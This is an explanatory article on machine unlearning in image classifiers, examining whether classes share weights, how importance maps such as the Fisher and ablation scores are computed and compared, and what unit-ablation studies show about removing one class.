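# Whether classes share weights in a neural network, and what this means for forgetting one of them

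## Classes, weights and selective forgetting

Selective forgetting, or machine unlearning, is the attempt to make a trained neural network lose one part of what it learned while keeping the rest unchanged. That part may be a class of images, such as cats, or a fact that a language model can state. Ordinary training does not give each class its own weights, so a class can't be removed just by finding its weights and setting them to zero. The network uses one set of weights for every input, and with many popular training methods each training example can affect every weight, as Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020) note in *Machine Unlearning*. How far do different classes depend on the same weights, and does that make it impossible to remove one class without harming the others?

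Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR and the California Consumer Privacy Act let people demand the deletion of their personal data, which a company may already have used to train a network. In face recognition, one person's photos can make up a whole class. Other requests concern mislabelled or poisoned training data, copyrighted material, or hazardous knowledge that a developer does not want a language model to pass on. Retraining without the data always works, but retraining a large network for every request is too expensive.

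### From pixels to class scores

A classifier takes an input, here a photo, and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. The photo enters as numbers, at least one per pixel, and passes through successive layers of units. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by its weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and in many designs replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the unit's activation. After training, the weights stay the same for every photo while the activations vary, so photos of two classes can use the same weights and still produce quite different activations.

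The simplest classifier computes each class's score directly from the pixels, using a separate row of weights for each class. *Loss Functions*, a university lecture by Farhadi and Pratt (2025), gives the example of a four-pixel image with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The cat row has weights of 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and a bias of 1.1, which gives a cat score of −96.8. The dog row gives a score of 437.9, so the classifier chooses "dog". The cat row does not affect the dog score. Classes in such a classifier share no weights, so deleting the cat row would permanently remove the cat class.

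Classes can share weights when a network has layers between its input and its last layer. Suppose a network that classifies photos of cats, dogs and trucks has several lower layers that end in three units. One unit responds to fur, one to a long front (a dog's muzzle or a truck's bonnet), and one to wheels. A typical cat photo gives the activations (1, 0, 0), a dog photo (1, 1, 0) and a truck photo (0, 1, 1). The last layer has the weights below, and all its biases are zero.

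| | Fur | Long front | Wheels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat row | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Dog row | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Truck row | −2 | 1 | 3 |

Each class still has its own row here, but all three rows use the same units, and the network uses every weight below those units for all photos. Real units seldom have such clear meanings, partly because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. But the broad layout is realistic. Early layers often capture simple features that many classes share, and deeper layers become more class-specific, as Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) describe in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*.

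The cat photo gets the scores 3 for cat, 2 for dog and −2 for truck. To turn scores into probabilities, classifiers commonly use the softmax function, which the textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* explains in detail. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum:

p(class j) = exp(score j) / Σₖ exp(score k)

For the cat photo this gives 0.73 for cat, 0.27 for dog and less than 0.01 for truck. The loss measures how wrong the output is, and equals the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Here it is 0.32, and it would be 1.32 if the label were "dog". Training lowers the average loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss.

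With softmax, the gradient for the scores is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. For the cat photo that is (−0.27, 0.27, 0.00), so the step raises the cat score and lowers the dog score. A photo of a cat therefore changes the dog row too. All three kinds of photo change the lower layers, and the procedure doesn't record which class changed which weight.

### Deleting the cat row

If the cat row is deleted, the network can no longer output "cat". The cat photo's only remaining scores are 2 for dog and −2 for truck, so the network classifies it as a dog with probability 0.98. The layers below the last one have not changed. The cat photo still produces the activations (1, 0, 0), which differ from those of a dog, so adding back a suitable row would restore a working cat detector. The deletion also raises the dog photo's probability of "dog" from 0.72 to 0.98, because "cat" was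 the closest competing class.

Baumhauer and colleagues call this the naive method and use it as a baseline for better ones. It does remarkably well on the usual tests. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, changed even less of the network. They subtracted 15 from a single number, the bias of one class in the last layer. They used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. Accuracy on the chosen class fell from 93.20% to 0%. On the other nine it rose from 95.53% to 96.14%, presumably for the same reason that the dogs gain above. The same method worked on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have many more classes. Zheng and colleagues do not recommend it, but use it to show how little the standard scores prove. They add that anyone who inspects the last layer can tell from the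 abnormally low bias which class someone tried to remove.

More elaborate methods may do little better. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, applied existing forgetting methods to whole networks and then to the last layer alone. One method trains the network on the unwanted images with random labels. On CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0% in both cases. Accuracy on the other classes was 92.93% when the whole network was trained and 93.39% when only the last layer was. By these scores, editing the lower layers as well had no benefit.

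Gao and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the network's internal activations to test what information they still contained. In the original network, the probe recognised the class with 94.02% accuracy. Random-label forgetting applied to the whole network reduced output accuracy on the class to zero, but the probe's accuracy was still 92.49%.

### What counts as forgotten

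*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) illustrates the problem with handwritten digits. A recogniser without an output for "9" may still hold information about nines and merely suppress it. The paper judges whether a network has really forgotten data by comparing it with one never trained on that data, and most later work uses the same standard.

The forget set contains the examples of the class, fact or concept to remove. The retain set contains the examples on which the network should perform as before, and any loss of performance on them is collateral damage. The retrained reference is a network trained from scratch without the forget set. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data end with slightly different weights, and the reference is strictly speaking a population of networks.

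Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, give a formal version. Let P be the distribution of networks that a forgetting method produces and Q the distribution that retraining produces. The method meets the standard at level (ε, δ) if, for every set B of possible networks,

P(B) ≤ e^ε · Q(B) + δ and Q(B) ≤ e^ε · P(B) + δ.

When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical, so nobody could tell from the weights whether the network had ever been trained on the forget set. The only known exact methods for neural networks involve full or partial retraining. Other methods are approximate, and their ε and δ are usually unknown.

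Forgetting data is easy if nothing else has to be kept. Golatkar and colleagues point out that adding enough random noise to the weights erases everything about the forget set, but it also erases everything else. The difficulty is in forgetting that set without damaging the rest of what the network learned, which is why it matters whether classes share weights.

The standard can require that the whole network look as if it had never been trained on the data, or only that its outputs do. Baumhauer and colleagues draw this distinction and call the second version weak unlearning. In what follows, output-level forgetting means that the network no longer gives the forgotten answer, whatever its activations still contain. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove in *Erased, but Not Gone* that a network can match a retrained one exactly in its outputs on all the data and still differ from it in its internal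 activations. For example, suppose the toy network has an extra unit that fires only for cats, and the unit's weights to all the class scores are zero. The unit would not affect the outputs, but a probe of the activations would still detect cats.

The gap also appears in practice. Yong and colleagues trained ten reference networks without the forgotten class and measured how closely other networks resembled them on images of that class, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Another network retrained without the class scored 0.800 on average. A network treated with the forgetting method SCRUB had 0% accuracy on the forgotten class and 98.98% on the rest, but it scored 0.517, lower than the 0.580 of the original network, which had forgotten nothing.

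A probe's accuracy on a forgotten class should be compared with its accuracy in a network retrained without that class, not with zero. Features that a network learns from other classes also help to distinguish the absent one. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the probe reached 77.35% on the missing CIFAR-10 class even in the retrained network, and in their one-class test on CIFAR-100 it did better on the retrained network (85.20%) than on the original (75.00%). Golatkar and colleagues make the same allowance in principle, noting that someone who has never seen a particular face can still infer that it probably has two eyes. The 92.49% after random-label forgetting on CIFAR-10 is suspicious because it is well above the retrained network's 77.35%.

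How deep the forgetting must go depends on why someone wants it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warns against treating the removal of data's influence and the suppression of outputs as interchangeable, since a method that achieves one may not serve the purposes of the other. A shop that no longer wants a product category in its search results may need only to delete the category's row. A person who demands the deletion of face photos has more reason to care about what the rest of the network retains, as does a developer who releases a language model's weights for anyone to modify.

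### Three meanings of "shared weights"

The statement that cats and dogs share a network's weights can make three claims of very different strength. They need names:

- *Common passage*: signals from photos of both classes pass through a weight.
- *Common dependence*: the network's performance on both classes depends on that weight, so that changing it makes both worse.
- *Inseparability*: no change to the weights, however many it touches, removes one class and spares the other.

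Inputs from different classes almost automatically pass through the same weights in the lower layers, and this overlap is weak evidence about whether the network can forget one class without affecting the others. The table illustrates this with the toy network. It gives the probability of the correct class for each photo in the intact network, after deleting the cat row, and after ablating (switching off) a single unit.

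| Photo | Intact | Cat row deleted | Fur unit off | Wheel unit off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.73 | none | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Dog | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Truck | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.47 |

The weights that feed the wheel unit process pixels from cat and dog photos as well as truck photos. Removing the unit halves the truck's probability but doesn't change the predictions for cat and dog photos, because the unit's activation on those photos was already zero.

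A weight can carry a signal that changes every class's score and still matter to no class. If we add a brightness unit and connect it to all three scores with a weight of 0.5, a photo with brightness 2 raises each score by 1. Dive into Deep Learning shows that adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so setting all the weights that compute brightness to zero would not change any prediction. The gradient that reaches the brightness unit is also zero. For the cat photo it is 0.5 × (−0.27 + 0.27 + 0.00) = 0, and the same holds for any photo because the predicted and the correct probabilities both sum to one. In this case common passage is complete, but there is no common dependence.

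Removing the fur unit, by contrast, lowers the cat photo's "cat" score to 0.33, which is chance level for three classes, and leaves the dog photo tied between "dog" and "truck". The cat and dog classes both depend on the weights that feed this unit.

Cats and dogs are separable at the output, since deleting the cat row removes "cat" and improves the results for dogs. The table does not show whether they are separable inside the network, because ablation changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. To be inseparable, they would have to resist every possible change, including those that weaken one weight and adjust another to compensate. A network retrained on only dogs and trucks would very likely still have a fur unit, because fur helps to tell the two apart, so forgetting cats to the standard of the retrained reference may not require changing that unit. Forgetting has to remove whatever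 the cat photos added, which could be in weights that matter little for recognizing dogs or spread thinly over the weights that matter most. A toy network with hand-chosen numbers cannot show which is true of a real one.

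## How a weight's importance for a class is measured, and how two importance maps are compared

In the toy network, switching off the fur unit was enough to show that cats and dogs both depend on it. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, too many to inspect by hand, so researchers compute an importance map, which scores every weight by how much the network's performance on a class depends on it. They often reduce the map to a mask, a list of the highest-scoring weights, and compare the masks of two classes. Whether the classes appear to share weights depends on which score the researchers choose and on how much two unrelated masks would overlap.

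### Scores from gradients

The cheapest scores use the gradient, which ordinary training already computes. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, average the gradient of the loss over the forget set and take its size:

mean-gradient score of weight i = | (1/N) Σₙ gᵢ(n) |

N is the number of photos in the class, and gᵢ(n) is the gradient of the loss on photo n with respect to weight i. The mask keeps the half of the network's weights that score at or above the median. Computing the whole map takes one pass over the class's photos.

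The weakness of this score is that gradients with opposite signs cancel. Suppose the toy network's fur unit has an input that is +1 for white cats and −1 for black cats, connected by a weight of 0.5, and the unit's other inputs bring its activation to 1 in both cases. A small increase in the weight raises the unit's activation for white cats and lowers it for black cats, so the gradient is −0.29 for a white cat and +0.29 for a black one. If the class has equally many of each, the mean gradient is zero and the weight appears unimportant, even though setting it to zero raises the average loss on cat photos from 0.32 to 0.36.

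The diagonal Fisher avoids this by squaring each gradient before averaging:

Fᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ gᵢ(n)²

The example weight now scores 0.085. The name comes from the Fisher information matrix, which has a row and a column for every weight and records how pairs of weights act together. For ResNet-18, the full matrix would have more than 100 trillion entries. Keeping only its diagonal leaves one number per weight, but *FGGM* (2026), a paper on training networks on one task after another, points out that this treats the weights as independent.

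The formula above uses each photo's correct label, and its full name is the empirical Fisher. The exact version considers every label y that the network might give and weights each by the network's own probability:

exact Fᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ Σ_y p(y | n) · gᵢ(n, y)²

For the example weight this gives 0.30, more than three times the empirical value, because the unlikely labels "dog" and "truck" would produce large gradients. The two versions can differ even more after long training. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017) point out in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* that for a quadratic loss the empirical Fisher is zero at the minimum. The gradient being squared is zero there, even if moving the weight would raise the loss steeply.

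Papers that use the Fisher seldom explain how they computed it. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, tested five versions of it in a method that holds important weights near their old values while a network learns a new task. The network learned the ten CIFAR-10 classes two at a time. Its final accuracy was 69.53% when no weights were protected.

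| Version | Labels used | Final accuracy | Added training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | All, weighted by probability | 84.91% | 345 s |
| Exact, 500 photos | All, weighted by probability | 84.57% | 41 s |
| Sampled | One, drawn from the network's probabilities | 83.77% | 190 s |
| Empirical | The correct one | 83.28% | 190 s |
| Batched | The correct one, with gradients summed over 128 photos before squaring | 83.38% | 40 s |

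Using fewer photos reduced accuracy less than using a cruder formula did, and van de Ven recommends using fewer photos when computing time is short. The batched version is probably the most common in this field, because popular software libraries use it. It also brings back cancellation, so a batch with as many white cats as black ones would again give the example weight a score of zero.

In practice this seems to do little harm. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free?*, compared squaring before summing with summing before squaring in the same kind of protection method. Squaring first gave 75.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 94.55% on a series of digit tasks, while summing first gave 75.38% and 95.59%. Similar results are to be expected in theory if the labels are drawn from the network's own probabilities, because the expected gradient for each photo is then zero and the extra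 terms from squaring a sum cancel on average. With correct labels this no longer holds exactly. The accuracy tests also measure how well a score protects whole tasks, which is easier than ranking the weights of a single class.

Computing the Fisher took Li and colleagues between 2.5 seconds and more than 14 hours, depending on the application. They show that a running average of squared gradients, which the common training algorithm Adam already keeps, can often replace it with almost no extra computation. But this average can't produce a map for cats alone, because it mixes the gradients of all classes.

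If the photos have no labels, there is no loss to differentiate. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024), in *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, instead add up the squares of the network's outputs and average the absolute gradient of that sum:

label-free score = (1/N) Σₙ | ∂‖f(n)‖² / ∂wᵢ |

Here f(n) is the list of outputs for photo n and wᵢ is the weight. This score takes about as much computation as the Fisher, and contributions from different photos do not cancel out. When they used it to remove the "lamp" class from a CIFAR-100 classifier, accuracy on the other classes was 76.36%, against 76.08% with the Fisher. But changing the outputs does not always change performance. If f(n) holds the raw class scores, the weights that compute brightness in the toy network would generally get importance scores above zero, although they do not affect any prediction.

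### Scores from switching parts off

A more direct method is to ablate the weight and measure the damage:

ablation score = L(with wᵢ = 0) − L(intact)

L is the average loss on the class. For the example weight, the score is 0.045. Measuring this score requires a separate test for every weight, or 11 million tests per class for ResNet-18, so researchers usually ablate larger parts, such as filters, which are groups of weights that detect one pattern anywhere in an image. Alternatively, they estimate the score from gradients. One estimate, used to choose which weights to remove from a network, is ½wᵢ²Fᵢ. For the example weight, it gives 0.038 with the exact Fisher and 0.011 with the empirical one. Multiplying the mean gradient by the weight gives zero, because the individual gradients cancel out in the mean.

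Ablating one part at a time misses redundancy. If two units both detect fur and either is sufficient, switching off one changes nothing, so both score zero, even though losing both would ruin the network's performance on cats. Setting a part to zero also differs from building a network without it. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, warn that setting parts to zero shifts the activations away from their normal range.

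Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, learn which weights to keep. They freeze the network and give each weight a number lᵢ, which sets the probability of keeping that weight. The probability starts at 0.9. In each training step they draw random numbers U₁ and U₂ between 0 and 1 for every weight and compute

sᵢ = σ((lᵢ − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and τ controls how sharp the choice is. The weight stays on if sᵢ exceeds 0.5. Training then adjusts the lᵢ to reduce the loss on a chosen task plus a penalty, α Σ lᵢ, which switches off weights that the task does not need. To find the weights of one class, Csordás and colleagues train one mask on all the classes and another on all the classes except that one. Weights that appear only in the mask for all classes are candidates. For CIFAR-10 this takes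 eleven rounds of mask training.

Learned masks account for combinations of weights, since the network has to work with all the chosen weights off at once. But the mask's size depends on the researcher's choice of α. The penalty also favours keeping only one of two interchangeable units, so two classes that could both use either unit might have different ones in their masks and seem to share less than they do.

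Shah and colleagues use a statistical approach, component attribution, which estimates each part's effect from many random ablations. Their method, COAR, works as follows for a single photo:

1. Switch off a random 5% or 10% of the network's components, such as its filters.
2. Record the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the wrong ones.
3. Repeat this tens of thousands of times with different random sets.
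4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the margin from which components were on.

The formula is

predicted margin = b + Σⱼ wⱼ·onⱼ

where onⱼ is 1 if component j is on and 0 if it is off. The fitted wⱼ is the component's contribution to the margin on that photo. To get a score for a class, Shah and colleagues average the contributions over photos of the class, subtract the average over other photos, and divide by the standard error of the difference.

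The researchers used 50,000 ablations for a ResNet-18 with 2,306 filters and 100,000 for a ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters. The same ablations serve every photo, but this still takes far more computation than a gradient. To check the scores, they ablated new random sets of filters and compared the predicted margins with the real ones. In the ResNet-50, with 5% of the filters ablated, the correlation was 0.65 for COAR, 0.34 for ablating filters singly, and 0.17 for multiplying gradients by weights. The effects of ablating single filters are thus a poor guide to the effect of changing many together, as most forgetting methods do.

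COAR also detects some redundancy. Suppose again that either of two fur units is sufficient, so the output is 1 if at least one is on. If 10% of components are turned off at random, losing one unit matters only in the 10% of cases where the other is off too. Each unit therefore gets a score of about 0.1, compared with zero under single ablation. The two scores still add up to much less than the effect of turning off both units, because a linear formula has no term for pairs.

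### Comparing two masks

The usual measure of how far two masks overlap is the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union. It divides the number of weights in both masks by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It is 0 if the masks share nothing and 1 if they are identical. Two masks that have nothing to do with each other still overlap by chance. If each keeps a random fraction r of the weights, a weight is in both with probability r² and in at least one with probability 2r − r². The expected index is therefore

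J₀ = r² / (2r − r²) = r / (2 − r)

| Fraction of weights kept, r | Chance level, J₀ |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 |
| 0.3 | 0.176 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 |
| 0.7 | 0.538 |

A raw overlap means nothing without this baseline. An index of 0.33 would be strong evidence of sharing between masks that keep a tenth of the weights, and no evidence at all between masks that keep half. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, checked the formula on ResNet-18 by comparing real masks with random ones. At four mask sizes from 10% to 70%, the overlap matched the prediction to within 0.0005. They express a measured overlap as its excess over chance, divided by the largest possible excess:

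(J − J₀) / (1 − J₀)

They call this a specificity index, although a higher value means that two masks are more alike. They measured an overlap of about 0.40 between the masks of different classes. An overlap of 0.40 gives an index of 0.10 when the masks keep half the weights, and would give 0.37 if they kept a tenth.

The Jaccard index can also compare two scores for the same class. Habbati and colleagues found that the mean-gradient and Fisher masks had an index of 0.83 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on CIFAR-100. Each mask keeps half the weights, so the two share about 91% of their entries on CIFAR-10 and 97% on CIFAR-100, compared with 50% by chance. Weights whose gradients cancel, like the one for white and black cats, therefore seem to make little difference to masks this large. Smaller masks, which keep only the highest scores, might differ more.

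A difference in size between two masks limits how high their Jaccard index can be. Csordás and colleagues trained a network to add and to multiply, and found that multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if multiplication used every weight that addition did, the index could not exceed 0.26. They therefore also divide the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller mask, which gives 1 whenever one mask lies inside the other. The chance level of this measure is the fraction of the network's weights that are in the larger mask. Csordás and colleagues say nobody knows how much sharing to expect in a network, so they rely mainly on how much performance drops when they remove a mask's weights.

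The formula for J₀ also assumes that a random mask is spread evenly over the network. Suppose two masks each keep 10% of all the weights, but take them only from the later layers, which hold half the weights. Each mask then keeps 20% of the weights in those layers, and chance alone gives an overlap of 0.11, about twice the 0.053 in the table. The excess would show that both classes depend on the later layers, but not that they depend on the same weights there. Computing the chance level separately for each layer solves this. As another control, Habbati and colleagues compare each class's mask with one computed from the retain set.

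### Early measurements, on tasks instead of classes

Researchers asked whether different tasks use the same weights before the question came up for classes. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced the protection method that van de Ven later tested. They wanted to know whether it gives each new task its own weights or lets tasks share. Their measure, the Fisher overlap, needs no mask. They scale the Fisher matrix of each task so that its diagonal sums to one, and compute

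overlap = 1 − ½ tr(F₁ + F₂ − 2(F₁F₂)^½)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If only the diagonals are used, this simplifies to Σᵢ √(F₁ᵢ · F₂ᵢ). The result is 0 if no weight matters to both tasks, and 1 if the two maps are proportional.

This measure also has a chance level, which can be high. If the scores in both maps follow an exponential distribution but are otherwise unrelated, the expected overlap is π/4, or about 0.79. Kirkpatrick and colleagues don't report a chance level, so their comparisons between tasks and layers are more informative than the absolute values.

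Their tasks used images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels on each side, with some of the pixels shuffled in a fixed way that differed between tasks. The network had six hidden layers of 100 units. When the tasks differed only in an 8×8 square in the middle of the image, they depended on similar weights at every depth. When they differed in a 26×26 square, which covers most of the image, the overlap was small in the early layers but remained high near the output. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' explanation is that the shuffled inputs have little in common and need different early processing, but the ten possible answers are the same for every task.

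Zenke and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a score that they collect during training. At each step they multiply a weight's gradient by the change in the weight, and they add up the results over the whole task:

ωᵢ = − Σ (gᵢ × change in wᵢ)

This score measures how much of the fall in the loss came from moving weight i. Zenke and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 2,000 units, which learned ten shuffled-digit tasks in turn. In the first layer, the scores of different tasks were uncorrelated. In the second layer, the scores became more correlated as ordinary training went on, which Zenke and colleagues consider the likely cause of the network's forgetting. When they protected important weights, the scores in that layer stayed largely uncorrelated.

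With protection, one experiment found heavy sharing in the later layers and the other found little. The networks differed, but the different importance scores may also explain the contrast. A new task can rely on an old weight without changing it. Such a weight has a high Fisher score for both tasks, but its ωᵢ for the new task is zero. Both results could be right if protected networks reuse old weights in the later layers and learn the new task by changing other weights.

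Csordás and colleagues also trained a network on a series of shuffled-digit tasks. They froze the weights that each task used and let later tasks reuse them. The tasks shared few weights until the free ones ran out, which happened first in the output layer because it had the fewest weights. The amount of sharing depended on spare capacity and on how similar the tasks were. None of these experiments measures how much classes overlap in a network that learns them together. Each shuffled-digit task contains all ten digits, and the network learns the tasks one after another.

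### Limits of importance maps

Gradient scores estimate the effect of only small changes to the current weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the diagonal Fisher by adding noise to the weights of a network that played the video game Breakout. Noise that mostly spared the high-scoring weights did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the scores are informative. They then restricted the noise to changes that should have had no effect according to the Fisher. This did as much harm as the noise that mostly spared the high-scoring weights. They concluded that their method was overconfident in treating some weights as unimportant.

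A weight's importance score can also change without any change in the network's outputs. Suppose we double all the weights and the bias that feed the toy network's fur unit, and halve the three weights that leave it. Every output stays the same, but the Fisher scores of the incoming weights fall to a quarter of their former values, and those of the outgoing weights quadruple. A mask of the highest scores could then contain different weights. The pruning estimate ½wᵢ²Fᵢ does not change, because the change in wᵢ² cancels the change in Fᵢ.

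For large datasets, researchers often compute the Fisher on a random sample, as in *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026). Two samples of cat photos will give somewhat different maps, so the overlap between those maps is a more realistic upper limit than 1 for the overlap between a cat map and a dog map.

A low overlap between two importance maps does not show that the network does different things for the two classes, because it may have learned the same computation twice, in different weights. Csordás and colleagues trained a network to compute two separate sums, a + b and c + d. It could have used the same weights for both, but it learned addition separately for each. In one type of network, removing all the weights needed for the first sum reduced accuracy on that sum from 100% to 2% and left accuracy on the second at 100%.

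A high overlap is also ambiguous, because most of these scores ignore whether a weight helps or hurts a class. The weight from the fur unit to the dog score has a gradient of +0.27 on the toy cat photo and −0.28 on the dog photo, so after squaring it looks about equally important to both classes. But setting it to zero lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.72 to 0.26 on the dog photo and raises it from 0.73 to 0.95 on the cat photo. The weight therefore adds to the overlap even though removing it hurts only the dog class.

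## What happens to each class when parts of an image classifier are removed

Removing a weight and testing each class separately shows whether the weight helps or hurts each class, which importance scores that square the gradient don't show. Researchers have tried this with single units, individual weights, and circuits, small sets of components that are enough to reproduce a network's decisions about one class. The work on units dates from 2018 to 2020 and used image classifiers that are now old. It began with a dispute about whether units that respond to only one class are important.

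### Single units, 2018 to 2020

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, measured how strongly each unit prefers one class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation on all other classes. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. In the toy network, the wheel unit scores 1, and the fur unit, which responds to cats and dogs, scores 0.33.

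Morcos and colleagues then set the activation of one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the loss on test images rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no relation to the rise in loss (a rank correlation of 0.095). In an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so removing a more selective unit tended to raise the loss less. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relation. They warned that studying highly selective units might be a misleading way to understand a network.

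The toy network gives a similar result. Removing the fur unit lowers the average probability of the correct class from 0.80 to 0.58, while removing the more selective wheel unit lowers it only to 0.64. The fur unit affects the average more because it serves two classes and the wheel unit serves one. The effect is much stronger with hundreds of classes. If one class out of 365 loses 50 points of accuracy, the average falls by only 0.14 points.

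*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) measured how switching off single units changed accuracy on each class. The network was AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained on 365 kinds of scene. Switching off a unit that responds to beds reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms. Switching off a unit that responds to waterfalls reduced accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last layer of filters, switching off the unit reduced accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

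Out of 365 classes, some class will always do worse by chance, especially with only 200 test photos per class. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues removed random combinations of units instead of single units. This did less damage to the worst-affected class, so chance alone doesn't explain the losses from removing single units. They also confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to the overall damage from removing it, but found that it predicts the largest loss in any one class fairly well. The findings of the two studies therefore agree, and the difference is in which kind of damage they emphasize.

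Removing a unit still does not always do the most harm to the unit's preferred class. Zhou and colleagues used each unit's selectivity for each class to predict which class would be worst affected. In networks they had not used to fit the prediction, they were right for 38% of the units, far more than they would get by guessing among 365 classes.

A class usually depends on several units. Removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had a negligible effect. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, extended this work to VGG-16, a deeper classifier trained on the same kinds of scene. They tested how well it distinguished one class from all the others, in a balanced test where guessing gives 50%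 accuracy.

| Units removed from the last layer of filters (512 units) | Ski resort against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Results were similar for the other classes. Removing a class's 20 most important units left an average accuracy of 53.0% on that class, while removing all the other units instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points.

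However, classes share these units. Each of the 365 classes has a list of 20 units, and the layer has only 512, so an average unit is on the lists of about 14 classes. Other classes also lost accuracy. The average over the 365 classes fell by 0.7 points, which is a total loss of about 255 points. Ski resorts can account for at most 100 of these, so other classes must have lost well over 100 points between them. Bau and colleagues found that the units with the clearest meanings, such as snow, were the ones that mattered to many classes.

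In a very small network, single units can matter much more. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network with hidden layers of only 20 and 10 units to recognise handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. They then removed the units of the first layer one at a time:

- Unit 12 cost 44.5 points overall. Accuracy on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 fell by more than 80 points each, and on 2, 3, 5 and 0 by less than 10.
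- Unit 19 cost 11.6 points, mostly on the digit 1.
- Unit 3 cost 25.4 points overall, but accuracy on the digit 5 rose by 5.7 points.
- Unit 6 cost 1.4 points, and three other units mattered about as little.

The network therefore had units that many classes needed, a unit that mattered mainly to one class, and units that hardly any class needed. When Meyes and colleagues trained 20 more networks from different random starting weights, the digits 1 and 4 usually depended on fewer units than the digit 2, but the pattern varied between networks, so how many units a class depends on is partly due to chance.

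They also removed units in pairs and found redundancy. For one pair, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes only when both units were missing. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* that removing single units cannot settle the dispute, both because of such redundancy and because the network learned its remaining weights before the unit was removed. The test shows what this network loses without the unit, but not whether a network needs to learn such units at all.

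To find out, they changed the training. They added a term to the loss that rewards or penalises the average selectivity of the units:

loss = ordinary loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α discourages selective units. In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, this reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, selectivity could fall to 40% of its normal level without reducing accuracy. Lowering it to about 5% reduced accuracy by about 2 points. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy in every network tested.

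Selectivity might have shifted from single units to combinations of units, so Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations. These had also become less selective, except in the last two layers of filters. An image classifier can evidently work without units that prefer one class. This is consistent with the results of Zhou and colleagues, which describe networks trained in the ordinary way. People who want to remove a class usually have to start from such a network.

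### Weights that only one class needs

A unit can serve several classes through different weights. The fur unit in the toy network passes its activation to the cat score through one weight and to the dog score through another. Morcos, Zhou and their colleagues all removed whole units, as *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) points out, so they could not detect whether classes used separate weights. Csordás and colleagues looked for this separation with their learned masks, which keep only the weights a task needs. For CIFAR-10, they trained one mask on all ten classes and ten more with one class left out each time. In the output layer, every mask kept the weights the all-class mask had chosen, so the network could still predict "airplane" even when the mask was trained without airplanes. They then tested the network with each mask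 on photos of all ten classes and compared its predictions.

Because the output layer stays the same, any loss must come from the layers below it. This makes the test more demanding than deleting a class's row, which leaves those layers unchanged.

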